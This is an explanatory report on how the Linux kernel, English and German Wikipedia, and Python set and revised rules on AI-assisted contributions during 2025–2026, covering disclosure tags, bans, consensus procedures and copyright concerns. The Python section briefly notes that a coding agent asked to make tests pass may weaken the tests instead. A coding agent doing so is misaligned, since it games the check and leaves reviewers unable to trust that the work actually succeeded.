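Other rules in the file grew out of maintainers' daily problems. PC Gamer's *the continued flood of ai reports has basically made the security list* quotes Torvalds's complaint in May 2026 that AI-generated bug reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He told people who found bugs with AI that somebody else had probably found the same ones, and that they should also write a patch if they wanted to add value. The Linux kernel documentation now likewise requires AI assistants to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it and state what they could not test. They must never send anything themselves, so a person has to review the report first.

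### The documentation maintainer asks for a consensus

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, a maintainer, asked on the kernel mailing list why contributors had to name the exact assistant they had used. Corbet, answering from memory, said the name would help developers find changes that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model, or if a model proved prone to a certain type of security flaw. He would not predict whether the name would ever prove useful for either purpose. Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", which would record that a contributor had used a model without advertising a company's product.

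Brauner suggested dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each subsystem ask for what it needed, since many already had their own page of instructions. Jeff Layton sent a patch to remove the requirement, arguing that many people ignored it, that it was free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that if people were ignoring the rule, the project should get them to follow it. He didn't care which model people named. He only wanted to know that an LLM had been involved so that he could review the patch accordingly. He said the tag was already useful in his subsystems and would become more so.

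Pinchart took a middle position. He saw little value in the tag but wanted contributors to disclose AI use somewhere outside the permanent history. He pointed to Kubernetes, a large project for running software across many computers, which required disclosure but forbade "assisted-by" lines. He also noted that the advisory board's guidelines would still call for disclosure if the tag disappeared.

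By 7 July Brauner thought his smaller change was ready, because "everyone seems to agree on that front". Corbet replied that he could apply it "if that's truly the consensus", but said he had not kept up with the whole conversation over a holiday weekend. Jori Koolstra saw broad support for the change but wondered whether to wait for the next summit.

 Jori Koolstra saw broad support for the change but wondered whether to wait for the next summit.

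On 22 July Corbet put the patch on a branch and sent it out again. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, wrote that he was still nervous about applying it because "I don't think it's my role to set this sort of policy". He asked the advisory board, where the policy had originated, whether it approved. Corbet had sat on that board for 18 years and had announced the previous December that he was stepping down, so he was now asking as an outsider. He also asked whether the shorter tag would be enough to stop a maintainer from stripping "Assisted-by" tags from patches before applying them, a practice that seemed to undermine the whole policy.

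The patch listed three developers as reviewers, and two more added their names about two days later. Five seconders would have been enough to put an option on Debian's ballot, but five reviewers don't oblige anyone in the kernel to act, so Corbet had to judge whether they represented the other developers' views. The change probably went in eventually, since Linuxiac was calling the tag "Assisted-by: LLM" by October.

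### Torvalds puts his foot down

Torvalds had already intervened on 14 July in a related argument about Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews kernel patches. The developer Roman Gushchin had complained of a "very anti-LLM position in general" that was getting in the way of a tool meant to make maintainers' work easier, according to The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork*. Torvalds replied on the mailing list for the kernel's media code that he was willing to "absolutely put my foot down as the top-level maintainer" and that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that anyone who had a problem with that could fork it or walk away.

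In the rest of the message, Torvalds wrote that nobody has to use AI and that it isn't perfect, though neither is human intelligence. He said he would "very loudly ignore" people who tried to talk others out of using it. He added that the project decides on technical merit, not out of fear of new tools.

No file changed as a result of Torvalds's message. The kernel's documentation had accepted AI-assisted patches since February, so the message gave contributors no new permission. It settled the question of a ban, because a patch barring AI from the whole kernel could take effect only if Torvalds pulled it, and everybody now knew that he wouldn't. The message did not address disclosure, so Corbet was still asking about the tag eight days later.

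It also left one conflict unresolved. The guidelines let a maintainer reject a tool-generated contribution outright. A maintainer who rejected every AI-assisted patch would be following the written rules, but this would be hard to reconcile with Torvalds's description of the project. Torvalds could bypass such a maintainer by taking the patches himself, though the message does not commit him to doing so.

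### Dropping the tag in Prague

The Maintainers Summit met in Prague on 8 October 2026, and LLMs were the main topic. Only about 10% of the changes in the 7.3 cycle carried the Assisted-by tag, while Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used LLMs. Corbet argued that the project should not keep a rule it was unwilling to enforce. Torvalds suspected that people hid their use of the tools out of shame, and feared that a compulsory tag might stop some from using them. Brauner called the tag pointless, but Shuah Khan still found it useful. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said that such a tag would help in deciding whom to spend time on.

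Attendees agreed to drop the tag, according to Linux Stans's account of LWN's report. Maintainers still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch, but the information no longer had to be in the changelog. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a passage from the same report that suggests putting it in the cover letter instead. The outcome matched what Ryabitsev had proposed in July 2025.

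Levin, who had written the text that introduced the tag, posted a patch the next day to remove it. Kroah-Hartman, who had opposed removal in July, now supported it. Pinchart argued that the project still needed to set expectations about AI use, even if some contributors would ignore them. On 13 October, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write in assembly language, the low-level code that compilers produce. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), he wrote that the project was not going to make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular tasks. He expected people to understand what they are doing. In these accounts, Pinchart was asking for disclosure while Torvalds was attacking bans on tools, so the reply did not really address the objection.

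Some headlines overstated the decision. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is right that the tag is no longer necessary, but the board's guidelines still ask contributors to be open about their tools. The guidelines don't quite match the summit's decision, because they mention changelogs as well as cover letters, while the summit agreed that changelogs could omit the information.

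The rule had lasted about nine months when its removal took effect, some weeks after the meeting. Linuxiac noted on 16 October that nobody had yet merged Levin's patch, but by November the published document had changed. An earlier version, the Linux kernel documentation's *coding assistants*, instructed an AI assistant committing a fix not to add a sign-off "and add an Assisted-by tag, as described above". The current version keeps the sign-off instruction but omits the tag instruction and the section that described the tag.

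The blogger behind LPAR, who opposes the change, objects that when defects turn up, nobody will be able to tell easily whether they came from LLM-generated code. Cook and Rostedt had seen this use for the tag in 2025, and a cover letter is a poor substitute because it sits in an email archive, apart from the code. But the tag was already a poor guide to where a fault came from, because it covered a tenth of all changes when far more involved AI, so the kernel lost less by giving it up than the original plan had promised.

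### Ruling or record

Each of these decisions had and needed Torvalds's agreement, but they differ in how much depended on him. One way to tell them apart is to ask whom an opponent would have to persuade to reverse each one.

Levin wrote the February document to record what a meeting had agreed, reviewers could object to it on the list, and Torvalds pulled it as part of a batch of documentation updates. His known contribution that winter was to keep the wording neutral. An opponent would have had to persuade the maintainers in general. Opposing the July message would require changing Torvalds's mind, because he based that decision on his position rather than on the maintainers' agreement. Many of them presumably agreed with him, but the dispute that provoked the message showed that part of the community did not.

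The removal of the tag is harder to classify. The people in the room reached a consensus, but Torvalds was among them, and everyone there had read his July message. Khan's view did not prevail, and Kroah-Hartman may have changed his mind as much because of the low compliance figures as out of any deference to Torvalds. People gave mostly practical reasons, two of which Layton had set out in July independently of Torvalds. The 8 October decision is therefore better described as a recorded consensus. Five days later, Torvalds defended it in terms that left little room for a new disclosure rule, and from then on anyone who wanted one had to persuade him too.

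Corbet had asked in July whether the community agreed, but the consensus Levin recorded came from about 30 people invited to the summit. The mailing list thread, which ran to more than 50 messages, came after the summit's decision. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, thought the change was certain to go ahead because key maintainers had already made up their minds.

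### What a final say is good for

The usual argument for a chief maintainer is speed, and the July message supports it. Torvalds's answer to Gushchin's complaint settled the question of a kernel-wide ban. Debian needed five weeks of formal discussion and voting to settle a similar question a month later, after a first attempt in February had stalled.

Torvalds's final say saved time only when he used it, and he mostly left the details to others. On those, the kernel was no faster than Debian. Gilbert and Levin sent their first proposals in July 2025, and Torvalds merged the resulting document in February 2026, a little over six months later. Debian took about as long to get from Lucas Nussbaum's first draft to a result. The tag survived three months after Layton proposed removing it, partly because people preferred to wait for the summit.

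Clear responsibility is a better argument. Everyone knows that Torvalds decided Linux would not be an anti-AI project, and if the decision turns out badly, he will have to deal with the resulting code. He also works under the rules he defends. On the day he replied to Pinchart, he submitted ten patches he had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Reviewers found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, and raised concerns about how the code freed memory. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, another kernel developer.

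The arrangement also makes it easy to correct a mistake. The kernel project tried a disclosure rule, saw that few people followed it and deleted it within the year, without a campaign or a supermajority vote.

However, a contributor who loses has nowhere to appeal. The advisory board can talk to Torvalds but can't overrule him, and the summit is invitation-only. Anyone may send a patch to restore the tag, but it would go to the same maintainers and finally to Torvalds. The person with the most power in the project answered Pinchart's objection publicly, but no rule entitled Pinchart to a better answer. Such authority can also discourage people from objecting, much as fear of a backlash had led some contributors to hide their use of LLMs.

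No one knows how many kernel developers agreed with Torvalds. Debian's published vote count shows how many voters would have accepted a complete ban, but Torvalds could dismiss the opponents of AI without learning what share of kernel contributors they were.

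## Consensus judged by argument: Wikipedia's rules on AI text

On English Wikipedia, a volunteer called a closer reads a finished discussion and writes down what the participants decided. The kernel developers had nobody in that role when Jonathan Corbet hesitated over the patch that shortened their disclosure tag. English Wikipedia used this procedure in March 2026 to ban writing articles with LLMs, with about 95% of participants in favour. German Wikipedia had adopted a wider ban a month earlier by counting votes, with 66% in favour.

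### From question to closing statement

Editors settle most disagreements on an article's talk page. When a question affects many pages, an editor can open a request for comment, which puts the question, often with a proposed text, on a central list where people who don't follow the discussion can find it. Anyone may answer. Participants usually write "support" or "oppose" in bold and then give their reasons, so the discussion can look like a vote.

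If the result needs a formal statement, someone asks for a closer on a noticeboard. The closer should be experienced and uninvolved but doesn't have to be an administrator (an editor with the technical power to delete pages and block people). Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions*, the most detailed description of the job, says closers must report a decision and never make one. Editors call it a "supervote" when a closer substitutes a personal opinion for the participants'. The essay says the ideal closer "honestly doesn't care what the outcome is", and that anyone who notices they want to close a particular discussion probably shouldn't.

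The closer discounts comments based on a misunderstanding of the question or Wikipedia's rules, and considers comments that merely agree with an earlier editor after the substantial ones. The closer then weighs the remaining arguments mainly by how well they rest on existing rules, so an argument about neutrality is stronger than one about style. The closer also considers whether one side answered the other's points. The number of editors on each side helps where a rule needs interpretation, because it shows which interpretation most editors find convincing, but it can't make up for an invalid argument.

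The essay nevertheless gives percentages as a "very rough guideline". A discussion with between 30% and 70% support usually ends in "no consensus", and the strength of the arguments matters more as support nears either boundary. Without a consensus for change, the existing rule normally stays. In August 2026, for example, an editor called Mz7 closed a discussion about how much experience an account needs to gain certain editing rights. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that 74 people had made 163 comments. Mz7 found consensus for one small change to how the requirement is counted and noted a general lack of evidence for anything else.

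Someone who thinks the closer misjudged a discussion can ask for a correction and then ask other editors to review the closure. The reviewers consider whether the closing statement fairly reflects the discussion rather than whether the decision was wise. For extremely contentious questions, the essay recommends a panel, typically of three administrators. A closure has only as much authority as other editors give it, and they expect later discussion to correct a bad one. A dissenter on Wikipedia therefore has a formal way to object that a kernel contributor lacks, but it works best for someone who can show that the closer misread the discussion, and someone who simply lost the argument has to start a new discussion.

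### Policy, guideline or essay

Wikipedia's rules vary in authority. Policies are standards editors are normally expected to follow, such as verifiability, which requires that readers can check an article's claims against published sources. Guidelines describe good practice and allow more exceptions. Essays contain the opinions of one or more editors, which may or may not have wide support. The advice for closers is an essay, so closers follow it because they find it convincing.

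Wikipedia's rule on writing articles with large language models is a guideline, although 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* and other news reports called it a policy. The label at the top reads, "Editors should generally follow it, though exceptions may apply." That wording is odd because the text below it prohibits a practice and lists the exceptions.

According to the essay on closing, the difference between policies and guidelines typically matters less than how much support each page has. Editors treat the guideline on reliable sources as if it were a policy, and the essay on discussing a change after somebody has undone it has strong consensus support despite being only an essay. The AI guideline also relies on older policies. Its first sentence justifies the ban on the grounds that LLM text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Editors could already remove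 a paragraph with invented references by citing the verifiability policy. The guideline also lets them object to text because an LLM produced it, without first finding a false sentence.

### Why the broad proposals failed

An earlier proposal for a Wikipedia policy on large language models would have allowed LLM text if editors checked the output by hand, including any references, and disclosed which model they had used. Others could have removed text that broke these conditions. According to a notice on the proposal's page, its supporters did not establish consensus within a reasonable time. English Wikipedia later agreed on a ban. The failed proposal's conditions resembled the ones Lucas Nussbaum later proposed to Debian, where they came second.

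Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed the text that succeeded. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) reports Lebleu as saying that editors had agreed change was needed but found the earlier drafts either too vague or too rigid. Vucense's *Wikipedia Bans AI* quotes Lebleu blaming "the standard issues of addressing complex, large-scale issues at once".

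A draft with several clauses can fail even if each clause is popular. If a draft has five clauses and a different 10% of participants object to each one, only half accept the whole draft, and a closer would probably find no consensus. Debian avoids this problem by letting voters rank rival texts. Wikipedia's editors can propose alternatives during a discussion, but they have no ranked ballot to choose among them, so drafters have a good reason to propose less.

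Editors therefore started with a very short rule. In the guideline of 24 November 2025, they wrote that LLMs can be useful but "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). Editors could still use LLMs to add sections to existing articles. Many editors saw the rule as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

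A follow-up proposal to replace it with something more substantial failed, but Lebleu told 404 Media that the recorded outcome was a "consensus for better guidelines" in the spirit of the draft. From this finding, the next drafter could see that participants shared the proposal's aim and that the wording needed work, which a vote count alone would not have shown.

Lebleu then opened the request for comment that led to the present rule, with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers find and remove faulty AI text. In *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, an issue of the Wikipedia editors' newspaper *The Signpost*, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) credit the underlying proposal to another editor, Kowal2701, and date the discussions about replacing the November rule to December 2025.

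The new text prohibits much more than the November guideline did, because it also covers rewriting and expanding existing articles. But it addresses fewer questions than the failed policy. It applies only to article content, requires no disclosure, sets no penalties and leaves the details of translation to another page. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised it to Adair for being simple and clear. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked its spirit but thought it wasn't strict enough.

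Circumstances had changed too. Lebleu told 404 Media that administrators were receiving more and more reports about LLMs, that editors were overwhelmed, and that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were turning to worry. In early March a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others, and Lebleu pointed out to Adair that such an agent can work around the clock. The effect of this worry is hard to separate from that of the better draft. The outcome of the failed follow-up suggests that most participants already wanted a stronger rule, so the wording probably decided whether one passed. The growing workload may explain why hardly anyone opposed the rule that passed.

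### The rule of 20 March 2026

404 Media reports the result as 40 to 2, while Vucense reports 44 to 2. Adair, writing three days after the decision, mentions a discussion with more than 40 editors, which fits either count. Support was above 95% on both counts, and the difference did not affect the outcome. Bluerasberry and colleagues call the consensus "SNOW-like", a reference to Wikipedia's snowball clause, which editors use to end a process early when one side has no more chance than a snowball in hell.

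The central sentence provides that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". There are two exceptions:

- Editors may ask an LLM for basic copyedits to their own writing and adopt some of them after reviewing them, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that a model can go further than the editor asked and change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.
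- Editors may use an LLM to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, translators must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct, and must check the original article's sources.

The first exception soon became narrower. On 23 March Adair quoted it as allowing an LLM to suggest "refinements", but by 21 April Bluerasberry and colleagues were quoting "basic copyedits". Reorganising a clumsy paragraph without adding facts might count as a refinement, but hardly as a basic copyedit. The rule is a wiki page, so editors can change it a word at a time. A notice at the top requires substantive edits to reflect consensus, and an editor who thinks one doesn't can undo it.

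The guideline also bars sanctions against editors based on stylistic or linguistic signs alone, because some people naturally write like an LLM. Editors should look at whether the text complies with the core content policies and at what else its author has recently done. Heise describes this as a reason not to reject an article for its style alone, but the rule concerns sanctions on people. The guideline sets no equivalent standard of evidence for removing a paragraph.

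The caution may not be enough for someone who has already been accused. In the Discourse forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years' standing reports being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. The editor complained to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, its highest body for disputes about conduct, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Both turned the complaints down. This is one side of the story, but it points to a gap in the procedure, since reviewing a closure, which helps people who dispute the rule, does little for someone who accepts the rule and denies breaking it.

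By late August, editors had not reversed the ban and had made it easier to enforce. Czarking0 and colleagues report an amendment allowing speedy deletion, without the usual week of discussion, of "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". The closer, Levivich, noted that the consensus was ambiguous about program code and templates. Choosing the more sensible reading would have been a supervote, so Levivich left the question open for another discussion.

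### German Wikipedia counts the votes

German Wikipedia decided a similar question through an "opinion poll" (*Meinungsbild*), which despite its name can produce a binding rule. The poll ended on 15 February 2026 with 208 votes for the ban and 108 against. In the table, the English column describes the rule of 20 March and the German column describes the rule the poll adopted.

| | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
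|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone | Regular contributors |
| How they decided | Consensus in a request for comment | Counted vote |
| Support | 40 to 2 or 44 to 2 (about 95%) | 208 to 108 (65.8%) |
| What the ban covers | Article content | Articles and discussion pages |
| Help with wording | Basic copyedits to the editor's own text | Spelling and grammar only |
| Machine translation | Allowed with checks | Allowed with full checks |
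| Sanctions | Style alone is not enough evidence | Permanent blocks for repeat offenders, only on very clear evidence |

The German rule goes further in other ways. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that contributors may not use AI tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one, or cite outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated. heise's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* predicts arguments over the citation ban, because many reputable journals now let researchers write with LLMs if they disclose it. AI-generated images need case-by-case discussion. Contributors may still use AI for research if a person evaluates what it finds.

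Supporters hoped that "By humans, for humans" would work as a seal of quality. Opponents doubted that anyone could enforce the ban without reliable ways to detect AI text, and argued that an article's quality matters more than how it was written. Some also argued that such a far-reaching decision needed a two-thirds majority. The ban passed with 65.8%, and heise's account of the objection implies that a simple majority was enough. A two-thirds rule would have required 211 of the 316 votes, three more than the ban received.

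Counting votes requires a rule about who may vote, or either side could bring in friends. Debian therefore has a roll of developers, and German Wikipedia limits its polls to regular contributors. English Wikipedia can leave its discussions open because a closer can discount a crowd of newcomers who repeat one another, but everyone then has to trust the closer's judgement about whom to discount. The people who counted the German votes didn't weigh the arguments, so nobody could accuse them of doing so unfairly.

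The German vote also gave every reason equal weight, so an opponent who thought the ban unenforceable counted the same as one who thought it old-fashioned. According to The Decoder, some supporters considered the extension to discussion pages excessive, but the adopted rule included it. An editor closing a discussion with the same comments could have reported agreement on articles but not on discussion pages.

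### What a closer would do at 60 to 40

The March proposal had 95% support, so weighing the arguments and counting the votes would in practice have given the same result. It would have passed under a simple majority, a two-thirds rule or Debian's three-to-one requirement. A closer could have rejected it only by finding that nearly everyone had argued from a misunderstanding of policy, and other editors would probably have overturned that closure.

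The methods can give different results when the participants are more divided. If 100 editors discuss the same proposal and 60 support it while 40 oppose it, a simple majority vote would adopt it. A closer would start by expecting no consensus, because 60% is within the 30–70% range, and then judge whether the arguments justify a different result.

The 60 supporters might show, with examples, that LLM text regularly cites sources that don't support it. If most of the 40 opponents reply that AI is the future or that the proposal is an overreaction, their replies have little basis in Wikipedia's rules, and a closer could reasonably find consensus for the ban. But the opponents might argue instead that the verifiability policy already allows editors to delete such text, and that banning the tool would lead to false accusations against honest contributors. This is a serious argument that accepts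 the supporters' evidence, so the closer would probably report no consensus, and the November guideline would remain in force.

Arguments from existing rules are less decisive here than in an ordinary dispute over an article. Editors can use the verifiability policy to decide whether to keep a particular sentence, but a decision to ban a tool that often produces bad sentences depends on how they expect the tool and its users to behave. Closers therefore have more reason to consider how many editors support each side, since that shows which of two reasonable positions the community prefers. According to the essay, closers differ over how much weight to give these numbers, so at 60 to 40 the outcome could depend partly on who volunteers to close the discussion.

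The German ban, at 65.8%, would have fallen in the range where English closers usually find no consensus. So would Debian's winning text. Among voters with a preference, 69% ranked it above "None of the above" and 58% ranked it above its closest rival. A divided community that follows the English practice will tend to keep its existing rules for longer. Whether that is good depends on those rules. Before November 2025, English Wikipedia had no general guideline on LLM-written articles, so each failed proposal left editors to handle such articles under rules that predated the tools.

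The number of participants matters as well as the margin. According to the essay, overturning a decision generally takes a discussion of equal or greater scope. Fewer than 50 people took part in the discussion that led to the ban, so reopening it wouldn't take a very large group. By comparison, 89 people discussed whether to put a weekly "article for improvement" on the Main Page, and Czarking0 and colleagues called that a relatively local consensus for such a visible page. One of them, Barkeep49, had closed that discussion.

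### Separate rules for each language

Neither the English guideline nor the German ban applies to Wikipedia's more than 300 other editions, where volunteers make their own content rules. The Wikimedia Foundation can intervene against individuals, and in March 2026 it banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors from all its projects, according to Bluerasberry and colleagues. Its decisions on AI have mostly concerned its own software and strategy. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) describes a decision to use AI to support editors and readers instead of generating content. The Foundation also suspended a planned trial of AI-written article summaries in June 2025 after editors objected.

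Other editions have welcomed tools that the English and German rules would largely exclude. Since April 2025, Korean editors have been able to use WikiVault, which helps them translate articles and write new ones in Wikipedia's style. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the tool is very popular there. WikiVault's inventor, Ykhwong, describes it as a "starting assistant" that doesn't replace editors. A contributor to the edition in Kannada, a language of southern India, recommends AI-assisted articles as a "game changer" but warns that checking the facts takes a lot of time.

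Small editions have few volunteers to write articles, so they have the most to gain from AI help, but they also have the least capacity to check the results. On the Greenlandic Wikipedia, faulty AI-supported translations accumulated until its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, who is not a native speaker, put the project's future up for discussion. The edition has since shut down. English Wikipedia's editors could argue for months about how to handle LLM text partly because enough of them could recognise what was wrong with it.

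## Elected councils: Python's guidelines on AI tools

Python's core developers elect a five-member Steering Council, which could ban AI-assisted contributions with three votes. The council has instead left AI tools to a page in the developer guide. One core developer rewrote that page in mid-2026, and others reviewed it like any other documentation change. In June 2026, the council told the developers of an experimental compiler that their work would be removed unless they got a formal proposal accepted within six months.

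### What the council may do

After Guido van Rossum stepped down in July 2018, the core developers chose a model of government by ranking several written proposals, as Debian's voters do. *Python governance vote (December 2018)* (2018) reports that 62 of the 94 eligible developers voted and that one model beat every other in one-to-one comparisons. Nathaniel Smith and Donald Stufft wrote the winning model, borrowing from the rules of Django, a toolkit for building websites. Their text became *PEP 13* (2018), Python's constitution.

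PEP 13 gives the vote to the core team, the volunteers who manage Python. A newcomer joins if two-thirds of those voting agree and the council doesn't veto it. Members who contribute nothing substantial for two years can lose their vote until they return. The team elects a new council after each yearly feature release, and voters rate every candidate from zero to five stars. At most two council members may work for the same employer. In December 2025, 74 of 106 eligible members voted (Durbin, 2025). This 70% turnout was about twice that of Debian's latest leader election.

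The council can accept or reject proposals, change the code of conduct and delegate its authority to others. It can't rewrite PEP 13 and can alter the core team's membership only under the rules there. Brett Cannon, a core developer, wrote in *An update on Python's governance* that the council otherwise has "absolute power", though it was expected to need it rarely. Under PEP 13, members have a duty to seek consensus before acting formally, prefer a standard process to individual rulings, and serve as a "court of final appeal" when everything else has failed.

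When the council does vote, each member must vote or explicitly abstain, and anyone with a conflict of interest must abstain. A proposal passes with more than half of the remaining votes. Expelling a core developer requires a two-thirds majority, which is at least four votes when all five members vote, and the council can't delegate that decision.

The core team can also remove the council or one of its members. One core team member publicly calls for a vote of no confidence, a second supports the call within a week, and voting lasts two weeks. If two-thirds of voters lack confidence, either the targeted member is removed, or the whole council is removed and an election follows immediately. At the December 2025 turnout, that would take 50 votes. The procedure protects the team against a council that imposes an unpopular rule. Someone who thinks the council has done too little about AI would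 more realistically wait for the next election, which is now due because Core Dispatch (2026) dates the release of Python 3.15 to October 2026.

### The normal route: an enhancement proposal

Most large decisions start with a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP), a document that describes a change and argues for it. Since 2019, an author from outside the core team has needed a sponsor, because badly prepared proposals took up a lot of everyone's time (*PEPs from non-core devs now need a sponsor*, 2019). The author posts a draft on the Python forum and revises it in response to comments. The council then accepts or rejects it, or delegates the decision to someone who knows the subject.

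On 25 June 2026, the Python Steering Council voted to reject PEP 797, a proposal about sharing objects between parts of a program (Python Steering Council, 2026). A month later, the council recorded that a delegate had accepted PEP 828, a change to asynchronous code, and that it had nothing more to do on the proposal.

Each PEP has a type. A Standards Track PEP changes the language or its interpreter, the program that runs Python code. An Informational PEP gives background and is not binding. A Process PEP sets out how the project works, and PEP 13 is one. Someone who wanted a formal rule on AI tools could therefore have proposed it in a Process PEP. An accepted ban would have had a named author, a recorded decision and the council's authority.

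### A page in the developer guide

The rules on AI went through a shorter process. The developer guide, a set of instructions for contributors, has its source files on GitHub, where anyone can open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that others review before someone with permission merges it. By May 2025, the guide had a page called "Generative AI".

Some developers found the guidelines unclear. In February 2026 Miguel Grinberg, a Python programmer and author, complained that the project was allowing LLMs, either openly or by failing to forbid them. He asked whether core developers could use them, for which tasks, and whether contributors had to declare it. Hugo van Kemenade, the manager of two recent Python releases, replied with a link to the guidelines (hugovk, 2026). Grinberg answered that he couldn't find where they covered contributions to Python's own repository.

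Mariatta Wijaya, a core developer, wrote the new version as a pull request. One draft instructed contributors to disclose their use of AI tools. Wijaya softened this during the review, and the final text makes disclosure "appreciated, while not required". Another participant argued against phrases such as "we discourage", because advice against particular uses would soon be out of date and people reading the page would probably be using AI already. The announcement, *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*, thanked the reviewers for a long discussion and called the new version "not a final word". The guidelines apply to every project in Python's GitHub organisation, not only to CPython, the standard version of the interpreter.

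The Python Developer's Guide's *Guidelines for using AI tools* makes contributors responsible for any change or bug report they submit, whether or not they used AI. They must review the tool's output in detail before submitting it and be able to explain the change in their own words. Contributors are welcome to use AI to understand existing code, fill gaps in their knowledge, and write comments, especially in a second language. They may not make a failing test pass by altering tests or removing features people want. A coding agent told to make the tests pass can do so by weakening them, and a reviewer who sees only that every test succeeded may not notice.

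Maintainers may close anything "not useful or productive", whatever tools the contributor used. They may also block people who repeatedly send such work, since it wastes reviewers' time. The page does not distinguish between core developers and newcomers, which answers one of Grinberg's questions.

These rules are only partly binding. Contributors who keep submitting AI output they haven't read can lose the ability to contribute, even if they think the guidelines are wrong. But hiding the use of an LLM breaks no rule if the contributor understands the patch and can defend it. Debian's developers reached much the same position by ballot in August.

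Maintainers could close pull requests and block people before the page existed, because Python's constitution gives the core team authority over the GitHub repositories. They didn't need the council's permission to enforce the guidelines. The page mostly tells contributors how the team intends to use that authority.

### The copyright argument

The wording on responsibility doesn't address whether contributors have the right to license LLM-generated code, the issue that had caused the most argument that spring. In *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a thread on the Python forum, a participant posting as ell1e objected to a change written with an LLM and suggested that Python consider banning such code. Contributors sign an agreement that lets the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, distribute their work. But ell1e argued that people can grant rights only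 over work they have the right to license, and that LLMs sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. The user usually can't tell when this has happened, and so can't prevent it. As evidence, ell1e cited a study that put the rate of plagiarism in generated text at 2–5% or more.

The example was a poor one because, as the first reply pointed out, the change came from a long-standing contributor and dealt with the internals of Python's own experimental compiler, so there was little elsewhere to copy. Another participant noted that the code mainly repeated patterns from the lines around it. Participants also objected that people would secretly break an unenforceable ban.

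Tim Peters, one of Python's earliest core developers, agreed that the danger was real but opposed a ban because it would teach people to hide their use of AI. He wanted contributors to be open about it, since a comment crediting a model would show experienced reviewers where to look for licence problems. He drafted a copyright section for the existing policy with help from Microsoft's Copilot. The section warned that AI output can derive from protected code even after extensive rewriting. It made contributors responsible for submitting only what they had the right to license and asked them to mark any part that an AI tool had materially influenced.

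He also knew from experience that reviewers rarely catch copying. He could recall only one patch to CPython with a passage copied verbatim from glibc, a C library under a more restrictive licence, and reviewers noticed because the contributor had said so in a comment. This supports both sides. Human contributors copied code before LLMs existed, so banning the tools wouldn't make the project safe. But if reviewers depend on contributors to admit copying, they are unlikely to notice copying that the contributor doesn't know about.

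Later in the thread, ell1e turned to that weakness. Peters's draft would make contributors guarantee that AI-assisted code was free of copyright conflicts, though its supporters conceded that neither contributors nor reviewers could be sure. A policy meant to inform people of the risk should admit this, ell1e argued. Jonathan Corbet had raised the same difficulty about the kernel's sign-off. Peters answered that the problem could be reduced but not solved, and that there was no known case of an AI-related licence violation in CPython, though he expected some existed. He also gave weight to the benefits. Another participant thought LLMs could relieve the core team's chronic shortage of time for diagnosing and fixing bugs, and opposed a ban even if the project could enforce one.

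Peters was more persuasive about the ban than about the guarantee. His draft asked contributors to promise that a model had copied nothing, but they can honestly promise only that they checked carefully. A best-effort standard, which another participant took to be his real position, would have been easier to defend.

No one had the job of ending this discussion, as a closer does on Wikipedia by reporting a consensus. A participant moved the thread from the forum's section for language ideas to one for general conversation, then wondered whether the core developers' section would have been better. To turn the suggestion into a PEP, ell1e would have needed a sponsor. Peters observed that leaving the policy alone was also a proposal, and "wins by default". A core team member who was "emphatically not on the Steering Council" said reviewers should now assume AI tools had played some part in every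 submission, but acknowledged that the council might disagree. Eventually ell1e withdrew, still in favour of a ban.

The guidelines that followed include a mild version of Peters's request for disclosure but none of his text on copyright. The older page had already assigned responsibility to contributors, so the guidelines' reference to it isn't a concession to the thread. Without Peters's copyright text, the legal question rests on the contributor agreement, which, as he pointed out, never plainly states that people must have the right to license what they submit. He thought the obligation was implied by a reference to the contributor's "valid copyright notice".

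### Why a compiler needed a PEP

The compiler in ell1e's example is a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which speeds up a program by translating parts of it into machine code while it runs. Core developers had been building it in CPython's main branch, the official copy of the code, since early 2024. They had described it in PEP 744, but that PEP was Informational, so no one had formally accepted the compiler as part of Python.

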